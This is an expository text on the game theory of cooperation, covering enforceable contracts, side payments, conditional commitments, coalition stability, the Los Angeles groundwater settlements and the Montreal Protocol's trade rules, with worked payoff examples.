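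In a private contract, the money usually goes to the victim instead of the state. Qin (2005) explains in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate* that one standard remedy puts the victim where he would have been if the other party had performed. In the running matrix that means paying him 3. A player gains only 2 by defecting on a cooperator, so the remedy deters a breach that is certain to be discovered. But common-law courts refuse to enforce a clause they regard as a penalty because it appears to exceed the actual harm. If only one breach in sixteen is discovered, a defector who owes compensation of 3 pays less than 0.2 on average, and a clause demanding the 32 needed to offset his gain would be more than ten times the harm. Ordinary contracts therefore work best where a breach is easy to prove.

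### Why both players would sign

Suppose that Row and Column can sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays a fine of 3, and that it takes effect only if both sign. If Column signs, Row gets 3 by signing too and 1 by refusing, since without a contract both defect. If Column refuses, Row gets 1 whatever he does. Signing never hurts Row and may help him, and the same is true of Column. Both refusing is also an equilibrium, but a player who sees any chance that the other will sign does better to sign.

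The players need the agreement to take effect only if both sign. If each could only bind himself separately, by promising to pay the other a penalty whenever he defects, they would face another dilemma over whether to promise, because each does better by not promising. By Qin's theorem, no pair of such penalties would lead both to cooperate in this matrix. Each penalty would have to be at least 2 to deter a player from defecting on a cooperator, but no more than 1, because a player who owes more than that will cooperate even with a defector, and the other can take advantage of that.

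When there are many players, one of them may refuse to sign in the hope that the others will go ahead without him.

### Paying each other to cooperate

A court that sets fines needs to know roughly what the players gain by defecting. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could often do without such fines. If a rancher's cattle damage a farmer's crops by more than the grazing is worth, the farmer can pay the rancher to keep them in. In 1994, Hal Varian turned this idea into a two-stage game. Each player first makes a binding offer to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. Both see the offers, then choose whether to cooperate.

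In the running matrix, the right offer is 2. If both players make it, the payments cancel when both cooperate, and the payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, each player now does as well by cooperating as by defecting, and against a defector he does better by cooperating. Neither player gains by changing his offer. If Row offers only 1.9, Column gets 3 by defecting against a cooperating Row and 2.9 by cooperating, so he defects and Row gets 2 instead of 3. If Row offers 2.5, Column cooperates, but Row gets only 2.5.

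James Andreoni and Varian tested the scheme in an experiment published in 1999. Their first player could get 9, 6, 3 or 0 and the second 11, 7, 4 or 0, with the payoffs in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the running matrix. Because offers had to be whole numbers, the theory allowed two pairs of equilibrium offers. In one, the first player offers 4 and the second 3. In the other, each offers one unit more, which turns the game into this:

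| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 5, 8 | 4, 7 |
| First player defects | 4, 5 | 3, 4 |

Cooperating is now the dominant action for both. The chance to make offers raised cooperation from 26 to 50 per cent, although in theory everyone should have cooperated.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested three games in which even the right offers do not guarantee cooperation. In one of them, the players get 40 and 52 if both cooperate and 28 and 24 if both defect. If the first player offers 12 and the second 16, mutual cooperation pays 44 and 48 and becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection is still one too, so the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Students in Santa Barbara played 25 rounds in groups of four. Cooperation rates across the games were between 11 and 18 per cent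 without offers, and between 43 and 68 per cent with them.

When the offered payments were large enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, players cooperated most often if the two payments were identical. They also cooperated more when the payments narrowed the gap between their earnings than when the payments widened it. The players seem to have cared about fairness, or to have used equal payments as a signal that both expected to cooperate.

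Varian's scheme still needs enforcement, because a player who has promised a payment would rather keep the money. Charness and colleagues suggest that the players could deposit the money with a neutral third party, as builders do when they post a performance bond. The third party only has to see who cooperated and pay out accordingly, and does not need to know what anyone gains by defecting.

### When free offers defeat themselves

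Varian allowed only one kind of offer, a payment for the other player's cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (working paper 2000, journal version 2005), Jackson and Wilkie let players promise payments for any combination of actions, including their own. They assumed that everyone knows all the payoffs, negotiating costs nothing and a court enforces every offer. Even so, the players often fail to reach the best outcome.

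The running matrix is one of the games in which they fail. Suppose Column has offered 2 for Row's cooperation, as in Varian's scheme. Instead of offering 2 in return, Row offers Column 1.1 for each player who cooperates, himself included. The payoffs are now:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| Row defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row has promised to pay Column if Row cooperates, which makes cooperating too expensive for Row, so he will certainly defect. Column knows this and cooperates, because he gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row gets 3.9, more than the 3 he would have got from the fair exchange of offers, but the two together get only 5 instead of 6.

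Column can do the same to Row. Jackson and Wilkie proved that two players can settle on an outcome only if it gives each of them at least what he could get if only he could make offers. In the running matrix, that player would pay the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate, defect himself and keep almost 4. An outcome would therefore have to give each player about 4, but their payoffs never total more than 6. The players cannot settle on any outcome, so in equilibrium they vary their offers at random.

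Side payments can even cause problems in a game that works well without them. One of Jackson and Wilkie's examples has an equilibrium in which each player gets 2, another in which Row gets 3 and Column gets nothing, and a third in which these payoffs are reversed. Without offers, the players could settle on 2 each. With offers, each can push the game towards the equilibrium he prefers, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which they make no payments and play as they would without offers.

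This failure occurs because each player uses his offers to manipulate the other. Varian's scheme avoids it by restricting what players may offer. Jackson and Wilkie expected such restrictions, bonds and third-party adjudication to emerge exactly where unrestricted offers fail. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, players who take turns making offers can sustain some kinds of efficient outcomes that players who make them simultaneously cannot.

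### Promises that depend on each other

The contract that needs two signatures is a *conditional commitment*, a promise whose content depends on what the other player has promised. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) studied how much players could achieve if they could make any such promise they liked, in *A commitment folk theorem*.

They illustrate the idea with a divorcing couple whose dispute is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer, or do without one. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everybody else. With the payoffs of the running matrix, Row gets:

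| Row's choice | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column cooperates without a lawyer | Column defects without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| No lawyer, defects | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate even though they play the game only once. Both hiring tough lawyers is also an equilibrium, since neither spouse gains by switching alone.

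The general result resembles the folk theorem for repeated games. For any two-player game, there is a set of commitments that makes every feasible pair of payoffs an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least the payoff he can guarantee himself. In the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs fill the kite on the graph of average payoffs, and the players can reach them without repeating the game.

In a repeated game, two players can average 3⅔ and 2 by letting Row defect in every third round. To get the same expected payoffs in a single play, they need a random draw that neither can rig. They can each pick 1, 2 or 3 at random and commit to Row defecting if the sum is divisible by three. The chance of this is exactly one in three as long as at least one of them picks fairly.

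These commitments must be irrevocable, and each must be able to respond to the other player's commitment itself, not to the action that results from it. If both players promise to match each other's action, both cooperating and both defecting would fulfil the promises. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions fulfils them. Each promise must therefore lead to a definite action against every promise the other player might make. Players can also choose to make no commitment, so the result does not depend on forcing anyone to take part.

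Kalai and colleagues treat the commitments as mathematical constructs and leave open which ones people could actually use. A client can dismiss his lawyer, for example, and a retailer can ignore his advertised promise to match a competitor's price unless somebody holds him to it. In most practical cases, a court still has to enforce the promise.

### The pumping race near Los Angeles

Cities and water companies that pumped water from the gravel beneath the plain around Los Angeles reached an agreement of this kind under court supervision. In 1985, according to Ostrom, an acre-foot (enough to cover an acre one foot deep) cost about $134 to pump, while imported water cost $240 wholesale. The ground also stores water for dry months. Replacing the storage in West Basin alone with water towers would have cost about $3 billion.

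If users take more water each year than rain and streams replace, the wells have to go deeper, which raises everyone's costs. Eventually the gravel can compact and lose its capacity to hold water. Near the coast, seawater also seeps in.

Californian law made the problem worse. In a shortage, people who owned land above a basin and used its water there were entitled to proportionate shares. A city or company that pumped water for customers elsewhere could take only the surplus, and the most recent of these users had to stop first. But a city or company that openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody knew how much water the basin could supply or how much others were taking, so nobody could tell whether there was a surplus. Lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend their claim later. Unlike a herder who holds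 back an animal, a pumper who held back could lose his claim to the water as well as a season's profit.

Landowners could sue to protect their rights, but the timing mattered. If they sued while there was still a surplus, they paid for the case and got nothing. If they waited until the surplus had been gone for five years, their rivals might already have gained the superior right.

### The Raymond Basin agreement

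The Raymond Basin covers 40 square miles around the city of Pasadena. Since 1913, its users had been taking more water than it could replace. Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers together. From 1914 to 1923 it behaved as Mancur Olson's theory predicts for a member with a very large stake, catching floodwater and spreading it over gravel beds, where it sank into the basin for everyone to pump. By the 1930s the city was no longer willing to provide such benefits to users who paid nothing, and it tried and failed to negotiate a voluntary cut in pumping with them.

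In 1937 Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers. The court asked the state's Division of Water Resources to investigate. The Division took until March 1943 to complete its draft report, at a cost of about $53,000. It found that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could supply 21,900, and it recommended cutting pumping to the lower amount.

Before the suit, the users would have gone on pumping if they failed to agree. Now a judge would decide who had to cut back, and nobody could predict his ruling. Ostrom simplifies the choice by supposing that landowners took 12,000 acre-feet and the cities and companies 18,000, and that the total had to fall to 22,000. If the judge ruled wholly for the landowners, they would keep their 12,000 and leave the others 10,000. If he ruled wholly for the cities and companies, they would keep their 18,000 and leave the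 landowners 4,000.

A proportional cut would give the landowners 8,800 and the cities and companies 13,200. Those are the amounts each side would expect on average from a trial that the cities and companies had a 40 per cent chance of winning. If both sides put the chance near that figure, the proportional cut was better for both because it spared them the risk and cost of a long trial.

Six months of negotiation produced a settlement that cut pumping proportionally, and all but two of the 32 parties signed it. One lawyer, Kenneth Wright, represented 16 of the parties, which helped. To avoid arguing about whose right was older, the signatories declared that each had been openly taking water against the claims of all the others, so that all their rights were equal in priority. They also set up a pool in which users badly hurt by the cut could rent pumping rights from others for a year.

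One of the two holdouts signed six months later. The other, the California-Michigan Land and Water Company, never did. The court could still bind the company because it was a party to the lawsuit, whereas an ordinary contract would have left it free to keep pumping as the others cut back. After a short trial to hear the company's objections, the court issued a judgment on 23 December 1944 that followed the settlement and forbade every party, including the company, to take more than its share. California's supreme court upheld the main part of the judgment in 1949.

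The judge also appointed the Division of Water Resources as *watermaster*, to monitor the pumping and report on it, and the users paid part of the cost. This monitoring let users find out who was cheating, which they could not have learned from a falling water table.

Talks failed in the 1930s but succeeded within a year of the report's release. The court provided facts that all sides accepted, made the alternative to agreement threatening, and had the power to bind the company that refused. The judge could have imposed a division of the water, but he left that to the users, who knew better which cuts they could accept.

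### West Basin and the pump tax

West Basin lies on the coast, where salt water was already ruining wells. In 1945, three of its several hundred producers sued the others. The state's investigators recommended cutting pumping to about 30,000 acre-feet a year, roughly a third of what users were taking. The users thought that too severe and negotiated a milder cut. It took effect as an interim agreement in 1955, once producers with a large share of the water had signed, so nobody had to cut back alone. The final judgment in 1961 limited pumping to about 64,000 acre-feet a year and bound producers who had refused to sign, including the city of Hawthorne.

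Because that is more than the basin receives naturally, the users also had to refill it. They had special districts set up to buy imported water, charge for pumping and inject fresh water along the coast to keep out seawater. Ostrom recalled in her Nobel lecture that the same companies, cities and citizens behaved very differently in the monthly meetings of their private association, in the courtroom and before the legislature, although they faced the same problem in all three.

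Orange County, immediately to the south, never divided up its groundwater and instead taxes pumping. In the Indiana laboratory game, a similar charge of just under 8 cents on every token in the common pool would lower each player's equilibrium investment to 4.5 tokens, the best level for the group. But the charge would take about 35 of the 40.5 cents each player gains, leaving him about 5 cents, compared with 16 in the equilibrium without it. The players therefore benefit only if the money comes back to them in some form. Orange County spends much of the revenue on refilling the basin.

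### How the basins stand

Both judgments are still in force. A review in 1955 found that the Raymond Basin could supply more than the investigators had thought, and the court raised the total to about 30,600 acre-feet. A board of users became watermaster in 1984. Water levels under part of the basin later fell again, and the users there agreed in the late 2000s to pump up to 30 per cent less than their rights allowed. In West Basin, the limit remains about 64,000 acre-feet. The wells along the coast hold back seawater, but salt water that had already got past them is still trapped inland.

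Few other places have done the same. Ayres (2015) counted only 24 such court cases in California, covering 32 of its 430 groundwater basins, and proposed that users act where the losses from overuse are largest relative to the cost of reaching an agreement. Reaching one was certainly difficult in the Mojave Desert, north-east of Los Angeles, where the local water agency sued the area's producers in the 1960s and gave up in the 1970s. The agency's territory was more than a hundred times the size of the Raymond Basin and covered several connected basins along a river. Users upstream could pump at the expense of those downstream, so they had less to gain from a common limit. Many owners of small wells also feared for their water and opposed the suit.

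The downstream city of Barstow sued the upstream users in 1990. Most producers eventually accepted a settlement based on proportional cuts, and in 1996 the trial judge imposed it on everybody, as the judge in the Raymond case had done. Some farmers who had refused to sign appealed. In 2000 the state's supreme court ruled that a judge could not override their older water rights merely because equal sacrifice seemed fair. The settlement still binds those who signed it, but the farmers who refused kept their rights.

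## Coalitions that some players stay out of

Voluntary agreements often bind only some users, as the Mojave settlement did, because nobody can compel the rest to join. Game theorists call a group of players who act together a *coalition*. Some have studied which outcomes a coalition could upset, and others have studied which coalitions will form when joining is voluntary.

### Outcomes that a group could upset

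In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only his own choice. Players who can talk might agree to change their choices together, so in 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter condition. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players of any size can make all its members better off by changing their choices together.

A single prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. One player counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. But if Row and Column both switch to cooperation, each gets 3 instead of 1.

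Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, proposed a weaker test for players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding agreements. It considers only joint moves that are self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would gain by a further self-enforcing move of its own. An equilibrium is *coalition-proof* if no group has a self-enforcing move that makes all its members better off.

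Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, apply both tests to the prisoner's dilemma. If Row and Column agree to cooperate, either of them can raise his payoff from 3 to 5 in the running matrix by defecting. Because their agreement is not self-enforcing, it does not stop mutual defection from being coalition-proof. The same is true on the shared meadow. If three herders agree to hold back one animal each, they each gain 0.5, but any of them would gain another 1.5 by putting his animal out after all.

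In the stag hunt, by contrast, hunters who both go after rabbits can agree to hunt stag instead, which raises each hunter's payoff from 7 to 9. Neither then wants to break the agreement. Hunting rabbits is therefore not coalition-proof, and hunting stag is a strong equilibrium. This assumes that the hunters believe each other, an assumption Aumann himself later questioned.

### Three herders out of ten

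Suppose a coalition can bind its members, for instance by a contract, but anyone may stay out. *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems* (Finus, 2004) lists three conditions for such an agreement to last. Each member must do better than with no agreement, no member may gain by leaving, and no member may gain by breaking the terms. A court-enforced contract ensures the last condition but not the other two.

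A coalition is *stable* if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Economists who study cartels developed this test. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) and a 1993 article by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco later applied it to countries that share an environmental problem.

If k of the ten herders hold back an animal, each of them gets k − 2.5 and each of the others gets k. The members of a coalition decide together, so they hold back only if k − 2.5 is above zero, which takes at least three members.

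| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member who left would get | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | 9 | 75 |

The stable coalition has three members. If one leaves, the other two no longer gain by holding back, so they stop, and the herder who left gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fourth herder gets 3 by staying out and would get only 1.5 by joining. Larger coalitions lose members until three are left, and the herders then gain 22.5 in total, compared with 75 if all of them held back.

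Although the herders are identical, outsiders earn six times as much as members. Each herder would rather stay out as long as three others join, and the model does not determine which three will join. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) compares joining to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

### Why everyone joins when little is at stake

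Barrett proves that, for a large class of dilemmas like the herders', the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members gain if they all cooperate. Let c be the cost of cooperating, and d the benefit that a member gets from each player who cooperates, including himself. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than c/d. In the meadow, c is 2.5 and d is 1, so the stable coalition has three members.

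If holding back costs more, each member needs more company, so the stable coalition grows. But a higher cost also means that the group has less to gain:

| Cost of holding back an animal | Stable coalition | Joint gain it achieves | Joint gain if all ten hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 27.5 | 55 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

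When the cost is 9.5, all ten herders join because the agreement would collapse if any one of them left, but each gains only 0.5. In one of Barrett's examples, 150 countries all cooperate because c is 149 and d is 1, and each gains just 1. This supports Mancur Olson's claim about small groups, except that a "small" group can have two members or two hundred, depending on the payoffs.

A coalition can also respond to a departure without collapsing. FAO describes a version of Barrett's model in which ten identical countries choose how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut is worth 10 to every country, and cutting q units costs a country 0.125q². A country acting alone cuts 40 units, and if all ten act alone, each earns 3,800. Members of a coalition take one another's benefits into account, so each cuts 40 units times the number of members, or 80 in a pair and 120 in a group of three.

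With three members, each member earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A member that leaves still earns 4,600, because the remaining two reduce their cuts from 120 to 80. A fourth country would earn 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The stable coalition again has three members, and it would still have three if there were a hundred countries. It raises joint earnings from 38,000 to 57,200, about 12 per cent of the way to the 200,000 that all ten could earn together.

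The members punish a departure simply by doing what is best for those who remain. One country's exit from a large coalition barely changes what is best for the others, so they cut only a little less. This punishment is too mild to deter anyone from leaving.

### The same limit with threats

If the herders repeat the game under a grim-trigger agreement and one of them breaks it, all ten would rather renegotiate than go without cooperation for ever. With two players, a round of penance by the cheat solves this problem, because the victim gains from it. Barrett examined whether this also works with many players. Suppose one herder does penance by holding back alone while the other nine put out their animals. Each of the nine gets 1 that season, but would get 7.5 if they let him off and everybody held back. They will therefore let him off, and a herder who expects this has no reason to fear the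 penance.

In a group of N herders, forgiving gives each of them N − 2.5, so the others will insist on the penance only if N − 2.5 is at most 1. This again limits full cooperation to three herders. According to Barrett, no other strategy can do better if players are free to renegotiate, however patient they are.

The largest group that can cooperate fully on the meadow is thus three, whether a court makes members keep their word or members have to rely on threats. This is because the most harm a cheat can do is to act as if he had left, so threats strong enough to stop members from leaving also stop them from cheating. Barrett therefore thinks the real constraint on agreements between states is getting countries to take part, rather than making them comply.

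### Coase and the empty chair

Ronald Coase's argument that people can bargain to an efficient outcome assumes that everyone takes part. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, added an earlier stage in which each person decides independently whether to participate. Those who do then bargain as Coase supposed. The outcomes range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs can prevent the efficient one.

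The herders may gain very little if all ten decide at the same moment whether to join, and none can tell what the others will do. A herder who joins gains 0.5 if exactly two others join, because he makes the coalition possible. If three or more others join, he loses 1.5, because they would have held back without him. Joining and staying out are therefore equally good if the probability that exactly two others join is three times the probability that three or more do. This happens when each herder has about an 11 per cent chance of joining. The coalition then reaches three members only about 8 per cent of the time, and the average joint gain is about 2 out of a possible 75.

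Bargaining between two people does not have this problem. If Row refuses to sign a contract with Column, no contract exists, so Row has nobody to free-ride on. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model contract negotiations and find that all consistent equilibria are efficient when there are two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, they find cases where every consistent equilibrium is inefficient.

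### What the others do when someone leaves

Whether a country stays in an agreement depends on what it expects the others to do if it leaves. In FAO's example, different expectations lead to very different agreements, although the payoffs are the same throughout:

| What a country expects the others to do if it leaves | Who cooperates | Joint earnings |
|---|---|---|
| (No agreement) | Nobody | 38,000 |
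| Stay together and cut less | Three countries | 57,200 |
| Regroup as suits them | A group of two and a group of eight | 168,000 |
| Give up all cooperation | All ten | 200,000 |

Chander and Tulkens (1997) reached the most hopeful of these results in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*. The *core* of a game is the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for its own members by breaking away. In a commons, what a breakaway group can achieve depends on what everyone else does afterwards. Chander and Tulkens assumed that the others would stop cooperating and each do what was best for itself.

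Under this assumption, full cooperation is in the core. A country that leaves alone earns 3,800 instead of 20,000, and nine countries that leave together earn 16,600 each. On the meadow, a herder who leaves alone gets 0 and nine who leave together get 6.5 each, compared with 7.5 each under full cooperation.

Pollution harms some countries more than others, so Chander and Tulkens added payments. Each country is reimbursed for its cost of cutting pollution and pays a share of the total cost in proportion to the harm that further pollution would do to it. Suppose one herder values the grass that each animal would eat at 2 instead of 1. Holding back ten animals costs 25 in total, of which he pays two-elevenths, or about 4.5, and the others pay about 2.3 each. He ends up with about 15.5 and each of the others with about 7.7.

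Barrett objected that the threat behind this result is not credible, because when one herder leaves, the other nine get 6.5 each if they continue to hold back and 0 if they stop. Chander and Tulkens (2005), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, replied that farsighted players look beyond the immediate loss from breaking up. Once they do break up, the player who left does worse than before and would rather return, so he will not leave if he foresees this. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, makes a similar case for players who can merge and break up freely and who care about the final outcome.

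How convincing this is depends on how much the missing player matters and how patient the others are. If the nine herders stop holding back for one season and this brings the tenth back, they each lose 6.5 that season and gain 1 in each later season, so they need seven seasons to recover it. Chander and Tulkens accept that tolerating a free rider may be rational if his part in the problem is small. They think it irrational if he has a lot of pollution to cut or would have paid much of the cost, because his absence then hurts the others badly.

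### Several coalitions

Chander and Tulkens assume that cooperation ends when somebody leaves, while Barrett assumes that it continues among the rest. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, let the remaining players decide whether to keep cooperating. In their model, regions that want to control pollution take turns to propose coalitions. A coalition forms if everyone it would include agrees, and its membership is then fixed. The remaining players go on negotiating, so anyone thinking of leaving has to predict what they will do.

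In their main example, each unit of pollution control is worth 1 to every region, and providing z units costs a region ½z². If four regions all cooperate, each earns 8. If one region acts alone, the other three do best by forming a coalition, and the region that left earns 9.5 while each of the three earns 5.5. The four regions therefore split into a coalition of three and one region acting alone.

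Five regions all cooperate. If one left, the other four would again split into one and three, and the region that left would earn 10.5 instead of the 12.5 it earns in the full coalition. If two left together, they would earn 11 each. By the same reasoning, all regions cooperate when there are 8, 13 or 20 of them, but not for any number in between. FAO's countries have payoffs of the same form, so Ray and Vohra's rule also applies to them. Two of the ten countries stay out of the main group and earn 26,400 each, and the other eight cooperate and earn 14,400 each.

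Since everyone can still propose full cooperation, the players will not accept an outcome that is too wasteful. With costs of this kind, their joint earnings are always more than a third of the maximum. A hundred regions form no more than seven coalitions, and a thousand form no more than ten. This is much better than Dixit and Olson's worst cases, partly because Ray and Vohra's players make offers in turn instead of all deciding at once.

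The result depends on the rule that coalitions cannot change. Without it, once one of the four regions had committed to acting alone, the other three could pay it to return. All four together would earn 32, so the three could give it 14 and keep 6 each, instead of the 5.5 they would otherwise get. But no region would accept an equal share of 8 at the start if it could stay out and be paid to join later. The regions would cooperate fully only after a split, and on unequal terms. Ray and Vohra point out that a commitment may also be costly to reverse, for instance if a region has already built factories without pollution controls.

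Chander and Tulkens discuss a 2003 paper in which Eric Maskin modelled players who negotiate in sequence and may at some point cut off contact with others. Maskin concluded that the players would not all join one coalition. Chander and Tulkens suspected that the assumption about cutting off contact already contained this conclusion, and Maskin acknowledged to them that everyone would cooperate without that assumption.

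### All or nothing

The herders could try to remove the temptation to stay out by agreeing that their contract takes effect only if all ten sign. A herder who refuses then gets 0 instead of 9, but if he and everyone else sign, he gets 7.5. Everyone signing is therefore an equilibrium, in which the group gains the full 75.

The difficulty comes when nine herders have signed and the tenth refuses. Under the contract, the nine should then go back to grazing all their animals. But they would do better to write a new contract for nine and get 6.5 each, and if the tenth herder expects them to do this, he will refuse. The condition therefore works only if the nine would really go back to grazing all their animals. Barrett raised the same doubt about Chander and Tulkens's threat.

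In Barrett's model, a treaty can credibly require only as many members as the stable coalition has. Most real treaties have more members than they require, which suggests to him that the requirement usually helps countries coordinate and does little to deter free riding. The users of the Raymond Basin did not face this problem because the court could bind the company that refused to sign.

### Groups that would not go ahead without everyone

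In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people would really refuse to cooperate in a partial group, which is hard to settle by argument. The 164 participants, at the University of Amsterdam, played in fixed groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, every player received 20 points and could contribute them to a common fund. Each point contributed gave every player in the group 0.4 points in some groups and 0.65 in others.

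In most groups, each round began with players saying whether they were willing to join an institution that would commit its members to contributing all 20 points. The volunteers learned how many had volunteered and then voted. The institution went ahead only if all the volunteers approved, and its members shared a cost of 2 points. Everyone else could still contribute any amount. Other groups played without this option for comparison.

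With a return of 0.4, three members who contribute everything earn about 23.3 points each, more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. An outsider who contributes nothing earns 44. Two members would earn 15 each, so an institution needs at least three members to be worthwhile. With a return of 0.65, it needs two. Players who care only about their own points should approve any institution of at least this size, and if everyone expects that, only the minimum number should volunteer.

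| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worthwhile institution | 3 members | 2 members |
| How often an institution formed | 43% | 61% |
| Share of these that all four joined | 83% | 68% |
| Approved when all four volunteered | 69% | 91% |
| Approved when three volunteered | 23% | 37% |
| Efficiency with the option | 51% | 70% |
| Efficiency without the option | 25% | 62% |

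The players did not behave as the stable-coalition model predicts. When an institution formed, usually everyone had joined it. When only some players volunteered, they usually did not go ahead, even when they would have earned more by doing so. The players seem to have expected full membership, since volunteers on average put the chance that all four would volunteer at more than 60 per cent. Full membership became more common with practice. With a return of 0.4, the share of institutions that included everyone rose from 70 per cent in the first five rounds to 86 per cent in the last five.

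The option to form an institution doubled efficiency when the return was 0.4. When it was 0.65, groups without the option already did well, and the difference between them and groups with it could be due to chance. When players refused partial institutions and none formed, they may also have become less willing to contribute voluntarily. In the rounds when groups with a return of 0.65 failed to form an institution, players contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though this difference is only marginally significant.

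Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the model they use, a player loses satisfaction in proportion to the average amount by which the others are ahead of him. Suppose three players consider going ahead without the fourth. With a return of 0.4, each member gains 3.3 points, but the outsider ends up 20.7 points ahead of him, which is 6.9 when averaged over the other three players. A member refuses if each point of this average gap bothers him at least about half as much as losing a point of his own.

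This explanation is less convincing when the return is 0.65. Each of the three members would gain 18.3 points, so a player would refuse only if he minded the gap about 2.7 times as much as his own losses. (The article gives 2.23, which fits a return of 0.6.) Players still rejected 63 per cent of the institutions that three players had volunteered for.

They may also have been trying to bring the fourth player in. The same four people stayed together for 20 rounds, and with a return of 0.65 a member earns 13.2 points more per round if everyone joins than if only three do. A member who gives up 18.3 points once therefore recovers them within two rounds if this persuades the fourth player to join. Many players seem to have been willing to carry out what is essentially the farsighted threat that Chander and Tulkens described.

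In the main experiment, members could not break their commitment. Kosfeld and colleagues ran another version with 52 people in which members chose their own contributions and paid a penalty for contributing less than everything. The players learned more slowly, but the results did not otherwise differ significantly.

This kind of threat works well in groups of four, because the three who refuse give up one or two rounds' earnings to win back a quarter of the possible contributions. Ten herders would need seven seasons to recover a similar loss, and in a group of 150 the others would each gain very little if one player came back.

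## Agreements between states: the ozone layer, mackerel and the climate

A judge could bind the water company that refused to sign the Raymond Basin agreement, but no court can make a state join a treaty, and a state that has joined can usually leave by giving notice. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, which in the stable-coalition model limits them to a few members whenever the gains from cooperation are large. But governments have some advantages over herders, because they talk all year round, expect to deal with each other for decades, and can often find out what the others have done.

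### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Each country bears only part of the harm its own CFCs cause, just as each herder bears only part of the damage his extra animal causes.

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrial countries agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to give them up by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and together they have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty covers.

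Members also had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop selling CFCs to them, and later stop buying their products that contained CFCs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, credit these trade limits with enforcing the treaty. If a country loses more from the limits than it gains by free riding, it will want to join, as long as it is sure that others will.

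Suppose ten countries have the same payoffs as the herders. Each country that gives up CFCs loses 2.5 and brings every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. Each country also gains 0.4 from each country it trades with, and members of the agreement trade only with other members.

| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 | 3.6 |
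| 3 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 11.1 | 9 |

Without the trade rule, staying out would give a country a payoff 1.5 higher in every row. With the rule, a country does better by joining once seven others have joined. Nobody joining and everybody joining are both equilibria, and all ten countries prefer the second. The rule turns the dilemma into a ten-player stag hunt.

A country that joins too early still loses a lot, because it gives up both CFCs and most of its trade. The negotiators at Montreal guarded against this by making the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Suppose the treaty in the example needs eight members. A country that signs when fewer than seven others do gets 3.6, the same as if it had refused. If seven or more others sign, it does better by signing too. Signing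 can no longer hurt it, as with the two-player contract that takes effect only if both sign.

The trade ban deters countries from staying out only if members would carry it out, which hurts them too. If one country in the example stays out, each of the other nine loses 0.4 by refusing to trade with it, but gains 1.4 if that country gives in and joins. Members also had reason to enforce the ban because factories outside the treaty could otherwise have taken over the business that the members' own firms had given up.

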